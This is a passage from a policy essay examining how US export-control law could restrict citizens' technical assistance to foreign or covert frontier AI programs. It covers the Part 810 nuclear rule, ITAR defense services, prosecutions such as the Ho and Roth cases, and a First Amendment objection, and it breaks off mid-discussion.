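# Controls on Citizens' Technical Assistance to Foreign AI Programs

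## Controls on help, as distinct from controls on goods

Export controls are laws that require people to get their government's permission before supplying certain things to foreigners. Most of these laws cover goods, such as weapons, machine tools and computer chips. A smaller group covers technical assistance, which is help a person gives through skill, training, advice or work, even if they supply no document or product.

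The United States has three main sets of rules on assistance. Part 810, a Department of Energy regulation, covers help to foreign nuclear programs. The State Department's arms regulations cover "defense services", meaning help to foreigners with listed military items. The Commerce Department's rules on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) forbid "US persons" from supporting certain foreign weapons and military-intelligence work. A US person is, broadly, a citizen, permanent resident, protected refugee or organization formed under US law. Boston College's *Key Definitions* warns that the definition varies between sets of regulations and sometimes within one.

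All three rules arose from concerns about weapons. They are relevant to artificial intelligence because much of what is needed to build a leading AI system is know-how, the practical knowledge of how to make something, some of it unwritten. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that the secrets behind AI algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. A researcher can remember many of them.

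### Items, technology and conduct

The simplest export control attaches to an item. Commerce's dual-use rules, the Export Administration Regulations, mostly work this way. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control office, sets out what they cover: everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made goods. Those goods are covered if they contain more than a set share of controlled American content, usually 10 or 25 percent by value depending on the destination, or if foreign plants make them with certain American technology. Whether a covered item needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going and who will use it. But an American-made chip remains subject to the regulations even after a third resale between two foreign companies, regardless of the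 sellers' nationality.

A file can also be an item. In January 2025 Commerce issued a rule that, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress, required licenses to export advanced chips and the model weights of the most advanced AI systems. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the working model. Commerce's under secretary for export controls later told his officials not to enforce the rule, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump. A provision on foreign-made weights was still in the regulations in August 2026.

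The regulations class technology as an item, alongside goods and software, but it can be exported without being shipped. The controls apply when it is "released". A release happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or when people exchange the technology in speech or writing, whether in the United States or abroad. If the foreign person is in the United States, the release is a *deemed export*, which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Under these rules, an engineer in Texas who explains a controlled chip-making process to a Brazilian colleague on a work visa has exported it to Brazil.

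The deemed export rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*. The rule does not cover releases to citizens, green-card holders or protected refugees. The arms regulations are stricter about nationality. Boston College explains that they treat a release as an export to every country where the recipient has ever held citizenship or holds permanent residence.

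Two limits on technology controls matter for AI. The first is that the controls apply only when technology is actually conveyed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that a brief look at a machine does not necessarily release the technology for building it, and that merely having the chance to see technology releases nothing. The second is that the regulations exclude a great deal of information: anything its holder has published without restriction, results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, the content of university catalog courses, and patents. Posting information on a public website counts as publication. One commenter on the draft rule called that a loophole, but the bureau confirmed the exclusion.

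A control on conduct, unlike a control on goods, depends on what a person does and for whom. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End Use and End User Controls* (2021) traces the authority for such controls to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress directed the president to control exports and also to control US persons' activities connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence services. Commerce's regulations apply to those activities by US persons "wherever located".

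The current eCFR text of *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* forbids "support", which includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of the listed weapons or intelligence uses. A prosecutor would have to show that the defendant was a US person, did the work, and knew what it might help, but not that any controlled document, chip or secret had been transferred.

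Real regulations mix these approaches. Part 810, for example, controls both technology and conduct. Polonsky and Eskelsen's *Department of Energy (DOE) Revises Regulations on Nuclear Technology Exports* describes the rule as covering deemed exports and also binding anyone under US jurisdiction who directly or indirectly takes part in producing plutonium or enriched uranium abroad.

Commerce's list of uses that people may not support does not include AI research as such, but Congress could add it. *The ENFORCE Act* (Johnson, Galan and colleagues, 2024) describes a House bill that would let Commerce require US persons, wherever they are, to get licenses for activities that support the development of certain AI systems.

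### An engineer who carries nothing

A hypothetical engineer, a US citizen, spent several years training large AI models at an American company. She flies to another country with no laptop, files or notes, and goes to work in a laboratory whose chips and software are all outside US jurisdiction. A training run there keeps failing. She looks at the charts and suspects one batch of data. She tells her colleagues to drop it and restart from an earlier saved copy of the model, and the run recovers.

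An item control has nothing to apply to here, because the engineer took nothing with her out of the United States. The deemed-export rule does not apply either, because the conversation took place abroad. It is less clear whether the ordinary rule on release applies. An engineer is not free to use controlled technology just because she remembers it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Important EAR terms and principles* (2014) expressly counted it as a release when people applied abroad the personal knowledge or technical experience they had gained in the United States. The bureau's 2015 draft narrowed this to uses of knowledge that reveal technology to foreigners. The final rule of 2016 dropped the paragraph, but the bureau explained that the provisions on inspection and on spoken or written exchange already covered the point. If the engineer recites a controlled process that she learned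 in the United States, she has released it, even if she shares no files.

When she worked on the failing run, however, she used her judgment, and she may also have drawn on publicly available methods and on things she had noticed that week in the foreign laboratory's own data. None of that is obviously controlled American technology, and the transfer rules do not apply to her unless she released controlled technology. The dual-use regulations also do not cover labor in general. The bureau wrote in 2016 that, outside two specific provisions, nobody needs to analyze services separately to determine what the regulations require. Her work therefore falls under US export law only if some rule prohibits the work itself.

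Only a conduct control reaches the skill and judgment of an engineer who carries no files, and whatever she works out on the spot, but controls on technology also reach any controlled technology she passes on from memory. It is hard to say how much of an AI researcher's value falls into each category, and the split probably differs a good deal from one person to the next.

### Neighboring restraints

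These controls are easy to confuse with other restraints on former employees, such as trade-secret law. That law prohibits taking or using a company's confidential information without its permission, but it does not restrict an employee's use of general skills.

A non-compete clause is an employee's promise not to work for the employer's rivals for some period, and the employer can waive it or decline to sue. A company that a government had barred from frontier AI work might be content to let its employees continue that work elsewhere.

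A security clearance brings a lasting duty not to reveal the classified information its holder has seen. That duty does not bind an engineer who has handled only commercial secrets.

An exit ban stops people from leaving the country, so it doesn't prevent them from helping a foreign AI program by video call, and it doesn't affect anyone who has already left. A control on assistance lets people travel but forbids them to help the program.

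### The question for frontier AI

Scher describes a situation in which this distinction would matter. His paper examines how governments could verify compliance with a proposed international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop research on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, but could still serve their existing models. Their researchers would still have their expertise, and some might get offers to work elsewhere.

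Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Governments that joined would promise not to assist prohibited research, and the draft's list of forbidden assistance includes funding, supervising, teaching and publishing. To show why the list must be so broad, Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. They name the deemed-export rule and the arms regulations among the legal tools the United States could use within its own borders. The deemed-export rule would not restrict an American who had already moved abroad.

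A treaty could halt all frontier AI work, a single government could bar some of its firms from doing it, or several governments could set up a joint project and reserve the work for that project alone. Each case raises the question of whether rules on technical assistance could stop the barred firms' researchers from helping a foreign project, or a covert one that hides from the authorities or treaty partners who would forbid it.

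Few enough people work on frontier AI that controlling their help to foreign programs is a practical question. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate under a wider definition of who matters. He also guesses that outlawing the research would reduce the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

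Even a small remainder could matter, because useful experiments can be small. Scher cites work by Peter Barnett on the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing capacity to develop than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. If governments cannot find all the machines, they have an obvious reason to consider controls on human help. That reason may not last, because, as Scher notes, once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need computing power but no human experts. A rule about human help would then do much less to stop it.

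For now the experts matter, so return to the engineer. Suppose that her government has barred her old company from frontier work. She has never held a security clearance, and she still carries no files. Four things that she might do next will serve to test the rules in the sections below:

1. She joins a foreign laboratory, moves to its country and works there on its equipment.
2. She advises that laboratory by video call from a third country, without ever setting foot in it.
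3. She publishes a paper that anyone may read. The laboratory uses it, though she has no dealings with the people there.
4. She stays in the United States and joins a secret frontier project, where all her colleagues may be Americans too.

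## The US nuclear rule: Part 810

Part 810 is based on section 57b(2) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The section, as printed in the U.S. Code, forbids anyone to take part, "directly or indirectly", in developing or producing special nuclear material in another country. Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium with more than the natural 0.711 percent of uranium-235.

The act allows two exceptions. An agreement for cooperation between the United States and the other country may specifically authorize the work, or the secretary of energy may permit it after finding that it would not be "inimical to the interest of the United States". The State Department must agree with that finding, and the secretary must also consult the Departments of Commerce and Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses American nuclear plants.

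The ban applies even when nothing is exported. An American who has lived in Shenzhen for ten years and helps design a reactor core there, on Chinese computers, needs permission. She has needed it from an early stage since 2004, when Congress extended the ban from production to development. Part 810 defines development as everything that comes before production, including design research and prototype tests.

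### Who is bound, and what counts as help

The regulation, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces as it stood in May 2025, applies to all persons "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Persons include individuals, companies, universities and every government agency except the Department of Energy. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the rule applies wherever the activity takes place, and that it may also cover foreign nationals and foreign companies for activities inside the United States. An American company is responsible for its foreign subsidiaries, contractors and licensees to the extent that it controls them.

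Part 810 does not define "jurisdiction". A citizen working abroad is clearly subject to US jurisdiction, but a green-card holder who has moved back home permanently may not be.

The rule is interesting for AI because of how it defines assistance. The definition covers "instruction, skills, training, working knowledge, consulting services" and any other help the secretary decides to include. Assistance may involve technical data, such as blueprints or computer code, but does not have to. Department of Energy guidance also includes "the transfer of knowledge and expertise" among the transfers the rule can cover.

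Part 810 defines technology as either assistance or technical data, whereas Commerce's dual-use rules define it as information and control it only when someone releases it. A definition like Part 810's would have settled the doubtful part of the AI engineer's case, her advice on the failing training run. A nuclear engineer who advised on a foreign reactor's test results would have given assistance, even if she revealed nothing she had learned in the United States.

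### The activities on the list

The rule applies to nine kinds of activity. Most are steps in making or handling nuclear fuel: purifying uranium or plutonium, enriching uranium, fabricating fuel, producing heavy water and reprocessing spent fuel. The list also includes developing, building and running reactors, and supplying technology for equipment specially designed for any listed activity. The law is about bomb material, but it also covers help with generating electricity because, the department explains, plutonium forms as a by-product in the spent fuel of power reactors.

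The department sets the rule's limits by looking at equipment. The rule covers the steam generator in a pressurized-water reactor because it is a basic part of the nuclear plant proper, but not the steam turbine generator in a boiling-water reactor, because it sits outside the reactor containment. The rule also excludes diesel generators, switchyards, uranium mining, and fusion reactors in themselves.

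Like the dual-use rules, Part 810 exempts public information and the results of fundamental research. In the department's examples, a university studying a new reactor design under contract to a company stays exempt if it is free to publish, but loses the exemption if the company may remove what it wants to keep as a trade secret before publication.

However, the department warns that a consultant's analysis of public information may fall under the rule if the analysis is not itself public. This would matter a good deal in AI, because someone who draws on published papers to tell a laboratory which methods will work at scale is supplying that kind of analysis.

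### General and specific authorization

Part 810 gives permission in two forms. A general authorization covers a class of activities in advance, and people who rely on it need only report what they are doing. A specific authorization is granted in response to a single application. Some safety work has general authorization, but people must notify the department before they begin. The examples below are based on the regulation and the department's answers to common questions.

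| What an American wants to do | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Give reactor designs to a company in France | A report within 30 days of starting |
| Advise on building a new reactor in India | Specific authorization |
| Share safety practices with an existing Indian reactor under international inspection | Notice, then written approval from the department |
| Help to end a radiological emergency at an inspected plant in an unlisted country | Notice; the work may start if the department does not object within 48 hours |
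| Help with uranium enrichment in any country, including Britain | Specific authorization |

France and India differ because of a list at the end of the regulation. A country normally gets onto the list by signing a "123 agreement", a peaceful nuclear cooperation treaty under section 123 of the act. According to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 Generally Authorized Destination List* (2026), the US government must also have no other policy or security concerns about the country. China and Russia have 123 agreements but are not on the list.

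Most recent changes to Part 810 have concerned this list. A 2024 law required the Department of Energy to look for criteria other than 123 agreements and to review the list at least every five years. The department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) added the Philippines and Singapore in November 2025. The energy secretary added Thailand in April 2026, bringing the total to 51 destinations, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

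An applicant for specific authorization must name the recipient and the facility, describe the help and estimate its value. The secretary then weighs ten factors, including how much the help would add to what the recipient country can already do and whether the country could get comparable help elsewhere. Small businesses told the department that their first request took up to 40 hours of legal assistance.

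Part 810 covers deemed exports, so employers in the United States also need permission to share controlled technology with some of their own staff. An employer in Tennessee does not need permission to employ a Chinese citizen until the job requires access to that technology. If the employer then needs specific authorization, the employee must sign a promise not to use the employer's technology for nuclear explosives or any military purpose, and the promise still applies after the job ends.

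Reports on both generally and specifically authorized work must give the name, address and citizenship of both parties, along with the nature and place of the activity. People who rely on a general authorization must also assure the department that the recipient will not pass the technology on to an ineligible party without the department's approval. Individual employees need not report generally authorized work if their employer has to report it.

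### Penalties and how often the government has used them

Anyone who willfully breaks section 57b faces up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. If the offender meant to injure the United States or to aid a foreign nation, the maximum rises to life imprisonment. The department can also impose a civil penalty of up to $127,973 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. That figure probably still stands, since AIHA (2026), an association for workplace health specialists, reports that the White House budget office told agencies to keep their 2025 penalty amounts this year. To impose a civil penalty, the department has to prove its case only on the balance of the evidence.

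Civil penalties for violating Part 810 are a recent addition. When GAO reviewed how the rule operated from 2008 to 2013, Department of Energy officials said they had never taken formal action over a violation and had not determined whether they could legally fine anyone. Justice Department officials knew of no prosecutions in those years. Congress later clearly authorized fines in the defense act for fiscal year 2019, and the Department of Energy issued its penalty rule in January 2023.

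It is unclear whether the department has fined anyone since. It may publish its penalty decisions but does not have to, so the lack of well-known cases is weak evidence that it has not. The department relies on exporters to report their own possible violations and asks them to do so within 30 days of discovery.

There have been few criminal cases. CNN (2017) called the prosecution of Szuhsiung Ho rare, and King's College London's *US engineer sentenced in nuclear espionage case* found that prosecutors relied on a previously unused provision.

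### The Ho case

Ho, known as Allen, was a nuclear engineer and naturalized US citizen who lived in Delaware and China. He was a senior adviser to China General Nuclear Power Company (CGNPC), a state-owned enterprise and China's largest nuclear power company. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2016) charged Ho, CGNPC and a company Ho ran from his Delaware home with conspiring since 1997 to take part in producing special nuclear material in China without permission.

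According to the indictment, Ho found American experts for CGNPC, signed contracts with them, arranged their trips and paid them. In December 2009 he told a contact by email that he was looking for fuel specialists, retired or still employed, from a particular American company. He asked the contact not to publicize the search because he did not want to alert the company.

Much of what the experts supplied was know-how. Two of them flew to China in 2010 to give presentations on fuel design. Another, preparing for a trip in 2012, told Ho he was adding material "as I continue to review in my mind my past work". In 2014 an expert helped by email to debug CGNPC's software for modeling nuclear fuel. The Chinese employee who had asked for help thanked him for being "a real good teacher".

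In 2013, a manager at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, took three technical reports from an industry research institute to CGNPC. Ho later mailed him a check for $15,555.20 for two years' services.

Ho pleaded guilty in January 2017 to conspiring to take part in producing or developing special nuclear material abroad without authorization. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison* records that a court sentenced him that August to 24 months in prison, a year of supervised release and a $20,000 fine. King's College London reports that a Tennessee Valley Authority manager had pleaded guilty in 2015 to participating in the development of special nuclear material abroad.

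The case shows that prosecutors can win a conviction for organizing technical assistance. The conspiracy count did not depend on classified information or a stolen blueprint. But the circumstances favored the government, because Ho had a home and a company in Delaware, his experts lived in the United States, and they left many emails, contracts and payment records. Even so, prosecutors said the scheme had run for nearly two decades before anyone was charged. The case is poor evidence of what the government could do about someone who had left the country permanently, because that would depend on arrest and extradition.

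According to the indictment, one of the experts wrote to Ho in December 2009 that they should check whether individual consultants might face legal problems over a nuclear technology transfer to China. The expert made the trip the following year. He was evidently worried about the law, so a clear and well-known rule might have stopped him. But Part 810 was already in force, and he had spent decades in the nuclear industry.

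### The engineer's four choices under a nuclear rule

Suppose the AI engineer with four possible next moves were a reactor engineer instead. She would need specific authorization to join a Chinese reactor laboratory, even if she had moved to China years earlier. If she joined a French one to work on ordinary power reactors, she would only need to report it. She would presumably have to file the report herself, because her new employer would not be under US jurisdiction.

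The rule applies to her wherever she is, so it would still cover advice she gave the Chinese laboratory by video from a third country. It would not cover publishing a paper.

Part 810 also would not apply if she joined a secret project in the United States with only American colleagues. Section 57b(2) concerns material produced abroad, and the department confirms that the rule does not cover technology shared between citizens and permanent residents inside the country. Nuclear law covers domestic projects through section 57a, which forbids anyone to own or possess special nuclear material in the United States without a license. A legislature that copied only the rule on foreign assistance would have no equivalent provision to use against a covert AI project at home.

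### What makes the rule workable, and whether AI has a counterpart

Everything in Part 810 relates to physical materials, namely plutonium and enriched uranium, and a laboratory can measure whether uranium exceeds 0.711 percent uranium-235. AI development produces a file of model weights, but examining the file alone would not show whether the model counts as frontier AI, because that depends on what other systems can do at the time.

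The closest substitute would be a threshold based on the computing power used in training, which someone with access to the records could measure. It would fit large training runs much better than research, since much research needs only a handful of chips, according to figures Scher cites. To reach a person running such small experiments, the words "indirectly" and "development" in an AI rule would have to cover work far removed from the training run itself.

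The list of activities would be easier to imitate on paper. A regulator could list training large models, designing their architectures and improving their training methods, but it would be harder to decide which supporting work to cover. The department can exclude diesel generators without losing much, because the equipment it most wants to control has few uses outside a reactor. Much of the work at an AI company, however, involves storing data, keeping computers running and making software faster, and businesses everywhere need the same skills. If the rule excluded that work, a foreign laboratory could still hire many of the people it needed, but including it would force ordinary software engineers to ask permission to change jobs.

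Industry size is less of an obstacle for AI, since the top companies' technical staff are few enough for a government to track. But Part 810 benefits from covering an industry that already deals with a regulator. Nuclear plant operators have licenses that they could lose, and companies file most of the paperwork for their employees. No US agency licenses frontier AI laboratories in this way.

Reporting through employers would also work least well for researchers whose firms have been barred from frontier work, because those researchers would be acting on their own. The Department of Energy faces a milder version of this problem. It publishes training slides on the "continuing obligations" of individuals who know nuclear technology, presumably because they keep that knowledge after leaving the job.

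Part 810 also relies on treaties. Five of the ten factors that the secretary weighs concern a country's cooperation agreement with the United States, its record under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or its acceptance of inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Foreign governments also give assurances before the secretary approves certain transfers. An official deciding which countries' AI laboratories Americans could help would have no such record to consult. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues might create one if adopted. Until something like it existed, the approved countries would mostly be US allies.

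The nuclear rule lets Americans help an existing foreign reactor run safely without a full application. The Department of Energy lets them teach risk assessment on the same terms, if they do not explain how to redesign the plant. Most people would want a similar allowance for AI safety, but such an allowance might be hard to enforce because methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also tend to make it more useful.

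### Should AI law copy it?

The best argument for copying Part 810 is that it already covers the skill and advice that item controls miss. It also shows that such a rule need not shut down a civilian industry. American companies only have to file a report to help reactors in dozens of countries, and the government learns from these reports who is helping whom. An AI version could allow work with most allied laboratories on the same terms and require applications only for the few destinations that worried the government. Most researchers would probably obey, if only because a conviction could end their careers at home.

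The best argument against a similar rule for AI is that Part 810's broad verbs are tolerable only because they apply to a narrow subject. A court can decide what counts as "directly or indirectly" participating in plutonium production, but participating indirectly in frontier AI might include fixing a bug in a free software library that every laboratory uses. Ten years in prison is a heavy penalty to attach to such a broad phrase. Congress could exempt public information and basic research, as Part 810 does, but so much AI knowledge circulates in papers and free software that the exemption might remove much of what the rule would otherwise cover. The government would also be copying a system that, according to GAO, had gone years without any formal action by the department in charge of it.

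The argument against borrowing from Part 810 seems much weaker if Congress takes only the definition of assistance and applies it to a list of named foreign laboratories than if the rule has to define a whole field of research. Americans would then know which laboratories they may not help, and nobody would have to decide whether their work counted as frontier AI. However, officials could not list a laboratory whose existence was still secret.

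## Defense services under US arms rules, and the free-speech objection

The State Department already uses a broad definition of help together with a list, though the list covers weapons rather than laboratories. Its International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control exports of military items and the help Americans give foreigners with those items. Lexaris' *Purpose and Definitions*, a copy of the opening part of the regulations, traces this power to section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act, which lets the president control both "defense articles" and "defense services".

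The articles make up the US Munitions List, whose 21 categories include firearms, missiles, warships, aircraft and military electronics. According to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026), an item belongs on the list if it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage" or is a weapon with an inherently military function.

### What counts as a service

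"Defense service" has three meanings in the regulations, as shown in the June 2026 text of eCFR's *Defense service*. The first is assistance, including training, that helps a foreign person with any of fifteen activities involving a defense article, from design and development to repair and use. The second is giving a foreign person technical data that ITAR controls. The third is military training of foreign units and forces, including informal instruction, correspondence courses and "military advice". American prosecutors accuse the pilot Daniel Duggan of giving China this third kind of help, which need not involve a listed weapon. All three meanings apply both in the United States and abroad.

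Repairing a part that is not itself listed can count as assistance with a listed item. In August 2026 the State Department gave the example of brakes on a listed aircraft. Commerce's dual-use rules cover the brakes, but an American who repairs them for a foreign owner while they are on the aircraft is providing a defense service, because the repair helps to maintain the aircraft.

An American can also provide a defense service without telling the client anything secret. Section 124.1 of ITAR requires the department's approval for assistance even if it relies entirely on information in the public domain. Brown University's *Defense Services* likewise warns faculty that military training counts as a service even if it consists of published research. For example, a physicist may sell a ballistics textbook worldwide, but she needs a license to teach a foreign artillery unit from it.

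ITAR's definition of a US person, also found in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign person* (2024), broadly matches the usual one but expressly includes government bodies. US persons keep that status when they move abroad. WorldECR (2020) reports that in January 2020 the State Department published 14 answers for US persons providing defense services abroad, explaining when they must register and how to get authorization.

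### Permission and penalties

An American who wants to provide a defense service normally asks the State Department to approve a proposed agreement with the foreign client. The department decided about 25,000 ITAR licenses of all kinds in fiscal year 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews* (2026).

The department presumes that it will deny applications for some countries. Caltech's *Sanctions and Embargoes* lists China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela among them. The list changes with foreign policy. Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026) reports that Ethiopia came off it on September 18, 2026. Syria followed on October 1, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department Of State Proposes Slate Of Revisions To The ITAR* (2026). The law firm stresses that Syrian applications now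 get individual review, not automatic approval. Americans also need authorization for most countries not on the list.

A willful violation of the Arms Export Control Act carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum prison term is twice the ordinary maximum for breaking the nuclear rule. Without proving willfulness, the department can impose civil penalties of about $1.27 million per violation at the 2025 rate or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also bar offenders from the arms trade.

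### When AI work falls under the arms rules

General-purpose AI models are not on the Munitions List. An engineer who helps a foreign laboratory fix a failing training run is therefore not providing a defense service, unless the model is for a listed item or she is training a foreign military unit. The rule depends on what the work is for, so the same advice could become a crime if the laboratory moved her to a project on missile guidance.

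Whether some items are listed already depends on their autonomy. According to Mondaq, under a State Department rule issued in September 2026, one entry for uncrewed vessels will cover those of 8,000 pounds or less only if their designers gave them special navigation abilities. Following waypoints, holding position and avoiding collisions are too basic to count. An American who trained a model to give a foreign navy's vessel navigation abilities beyond these would be helping to develop a defense article. The department also intends to review its controls on autonomous capabilities, so it may add more such entries.

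Category XI(b) of the US Munitions List also covers certain intelligence-related systems and software, including those that "analyze and produce information from" the electromagnetic spectrum, according to KPMG's *US State Department extends USML modification* (2026). A model built to sift intercepted radio traffic for a foreign spy agency could well be covered. The wording is officially temporary, but the State Department (2026) extended it in August for another two years.

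The brake example suggests that engineers working on an unlisted model could come under the rule if someone installed the model in a listed weapon. An American who retrained an ordinary commercial model inside a foreign targeting system would presumably be helping to modify the system. Mondaq's *Department Of State Proposes Targeted ITAR And USML Decontrols* (2026) describes a proposal that would keep certain components off the list even after someone reuses them in a different weapon. The proposal might exempt the maker of such a component, but it would not allow an American to help a foreigner with the weapon.

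The State Department probably has the legal power to list frontier AI as a defense article. The advantage that such systems offer to armies and spy agencies arguably meets the department's test for listing, and Category XXI lets officials add an unlisted article while they prepare a permanent entry. The Arms Export Control Act also bars courts from reviewing the decision to designate something a defense article. Once the systems were listed, helping a foreign person develop them would be a defense service, even if that person were a colleague in the same San Francisco office.

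The department is currently moving in the opposite direction. In its October 2026 proposal, it asks the public to identify items that are in normal commercial use, or so widely available abroad that they no longer provide a critical advantage. ExecutiveGov reports that a 90-day overhaul of ITAR, which ended that month, was meant to shrink the list so that officials could concentrate on the riskiest cases. Adding software as commercially important as AI at the same time would be odd, although a serious incident could change the department's position.

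### The 2024 proposal on intelligence work

A narrower way to reach some AI work would be to drop the requirement that the assistance involve a listed item. The State Department (2024) proposed this for military assistance and for paid assistance that "creates, supports, or improves intelligence activities", including analysis and consulting. In both cases, the recipient would be a foreign government, unit or force, or its "proxy or agent". The law firm ArentFox Schiff calls help to foreign intelligence agencies "a murky area" under the current definition of a defense service.

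The proposal covers a broad class of acts but would exempt ordinary office computing services and advice consisting entirely of scientific, mathematical or engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. An American could still give a foreign intelligence agency a standard lecture on neural networks, but would need permission to advise it for pay on building a model that identifies informants.

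The department included the payment requirement to avoid regulating volunteers, such as hobbyists who comment on public satellite images of the war in Ukraine. Payment could include gifts, lodging or political favors as well as money. The department also asked whether it should cover unpaid help that a foreign person had solicited.

A state-run AI laboratory might count as a government's agent under this wording, but the help would still have to serve intelligence or military work. A secret project to build a general-purpose model could fall outside the rule until officials showed how its sponsor intended to use the model. The proposal had not changed the definition by June 2026. Redstone GCI's *Recent ITAR Amendments Expand the U.S. Munitions List and Indicate Further Expansion*, a consultancy's account of the 2025 amendments, lists defense services among the areas where changes are still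 planned.

### Three cases

John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist and retired professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to steer drones with plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to control airflow over a wing. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to the research. He also took project material on a trip to China in 2006 and had a paper containing project data emailed to him there, although a university official had warned him about export controls.

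A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and exporting defense articles and services without a license, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. He argued on appeal that the data did not belong on the Munitions List. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit rejected this argument in 2011. It also held that the government had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the list.

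Roth's case is a useful guide to how listing frontier AI would affect universities, because much of his offense took place on an American campus with students the university had admitted. It is less useful for cases involving only advice, because he also passed on controlled data.

Noshir Gowadia, a naturalized citizen, had helped design the propulsion system of the B-2 stealth bomber at Northrop. Between 2003 and 2005 he made six trips to China, where he helped design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder for heat-seeking weapons to detect. Prosecutors said China paid him at least $110,000.

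Gowadia's lawyers said he had relied on basic engineering and public information. In 2010 a federal jury in Honolulu convicted him on 14 of 17 counts, including arms export violations, disclosing classified information, money laundering and tax offenses. He received 32 years in prison. China evidently wanted him to apply his design skill to a new Chinese missile, and in that respect he resembles an AI researcher hired to improve somebody else's model. But his disclosure of classified information makes it impossible to tell how severely a court would have punished the design work alone.

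The third case concerned hacking work and involved no secret blueprint. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, who had worked for US intelligence agencies or the military, became senior managers at a company in the United Arab Emirates that hacked computers and phones for the Emirati government. They had previously done similar work for an American company under an agreement that the State Department had approved. When they moved to the Emirati company, they got no approval of their own, despite repeated warnings that the work was a defense service. Their teams built tools that could break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything.

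The Justice Department charged the three men (two US citizens and one former citizen) with conspiring to break arms export and computer fraud laws. In September 2021 they settled through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charges if the defendants keep its terms. None of them went to prison, but they agreed to pay a combined $1,685,000, cooperate with investigators, accept limits on their future work and never again hold a US security clearance.

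Of the three cases, this one is closest to the AI engineer's first choice, which is to join a foreign laboratory and work there on its equipment. A foreign employer hired people for their skills, and they worked largely abroad. The Emirates were not even on the list of countries facing presumptive refusal. But the government could also charge the men with hacking, which is a crime regardless of the arms rules, and it would not have that option against most AI researchers. Because the men settled, no judge had to decide how far the definition of a defense service extends.

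### The free-speech objection

Defendants in cases about advice can also appeal to the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Their argument would run as follows:

1. Technical advice is speech.
2. A rule that makes people get a license before they speak is a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before anyone has heard what they want to say.
3. Therefore a license requirement for technical advice is unconstitutional.

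The conclusion does not follow from the two stated premises. American courts apply a heavy presumption against prior restraints, but the government can overcome it. To win, the defendant needs a further premise, that the government's reasons for this restraint are too weak or its procedures too loose. Both stated premises also need qualifying.

### Whether advice is speech

The Supreme Court largely accepted the first premise in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A Los Angeles group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers how to use international law and petition the United Nations. The State Department had designated both as terrorist organizations, and federal law made it a crime to give such organizations "material support", including training and expert advice.

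The Court rejected the government's argument that the law regulated conduct and affected speech only incidentally. In this case, communicating a message triggered the law, and whether the message was legal depended on its content. The law forbade advice based on specialized knowledge but not advice based on general knowledge. A ban on explaining to a foreign laboratory why its training run keeps failing would be very similar.

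Much of an AI engineer's job, such as starting training runs, repairing data pipelines and managing machines, is harder to describe as speech because it does not require an audience. Computer code falls somewhere in between. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that courts may consider what the code does when it runs. By that reasoning, the government could regulate code more easily than a lecture.

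A defendant can therefore expect a court to treat advice as protected speech, but not an entire job. A law that regulates employment and services would be safer from a free-speech challenge than one that regulates advice, but it would miss a colleague who helps over the phone as a favor.

### Whether the license is an unlawful prior restraint

The leading decision on arms assistance is *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), from the appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Edler, an aerospace manufacturer, had no license when it helped French companies with a technique for making missile parts. It argued that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

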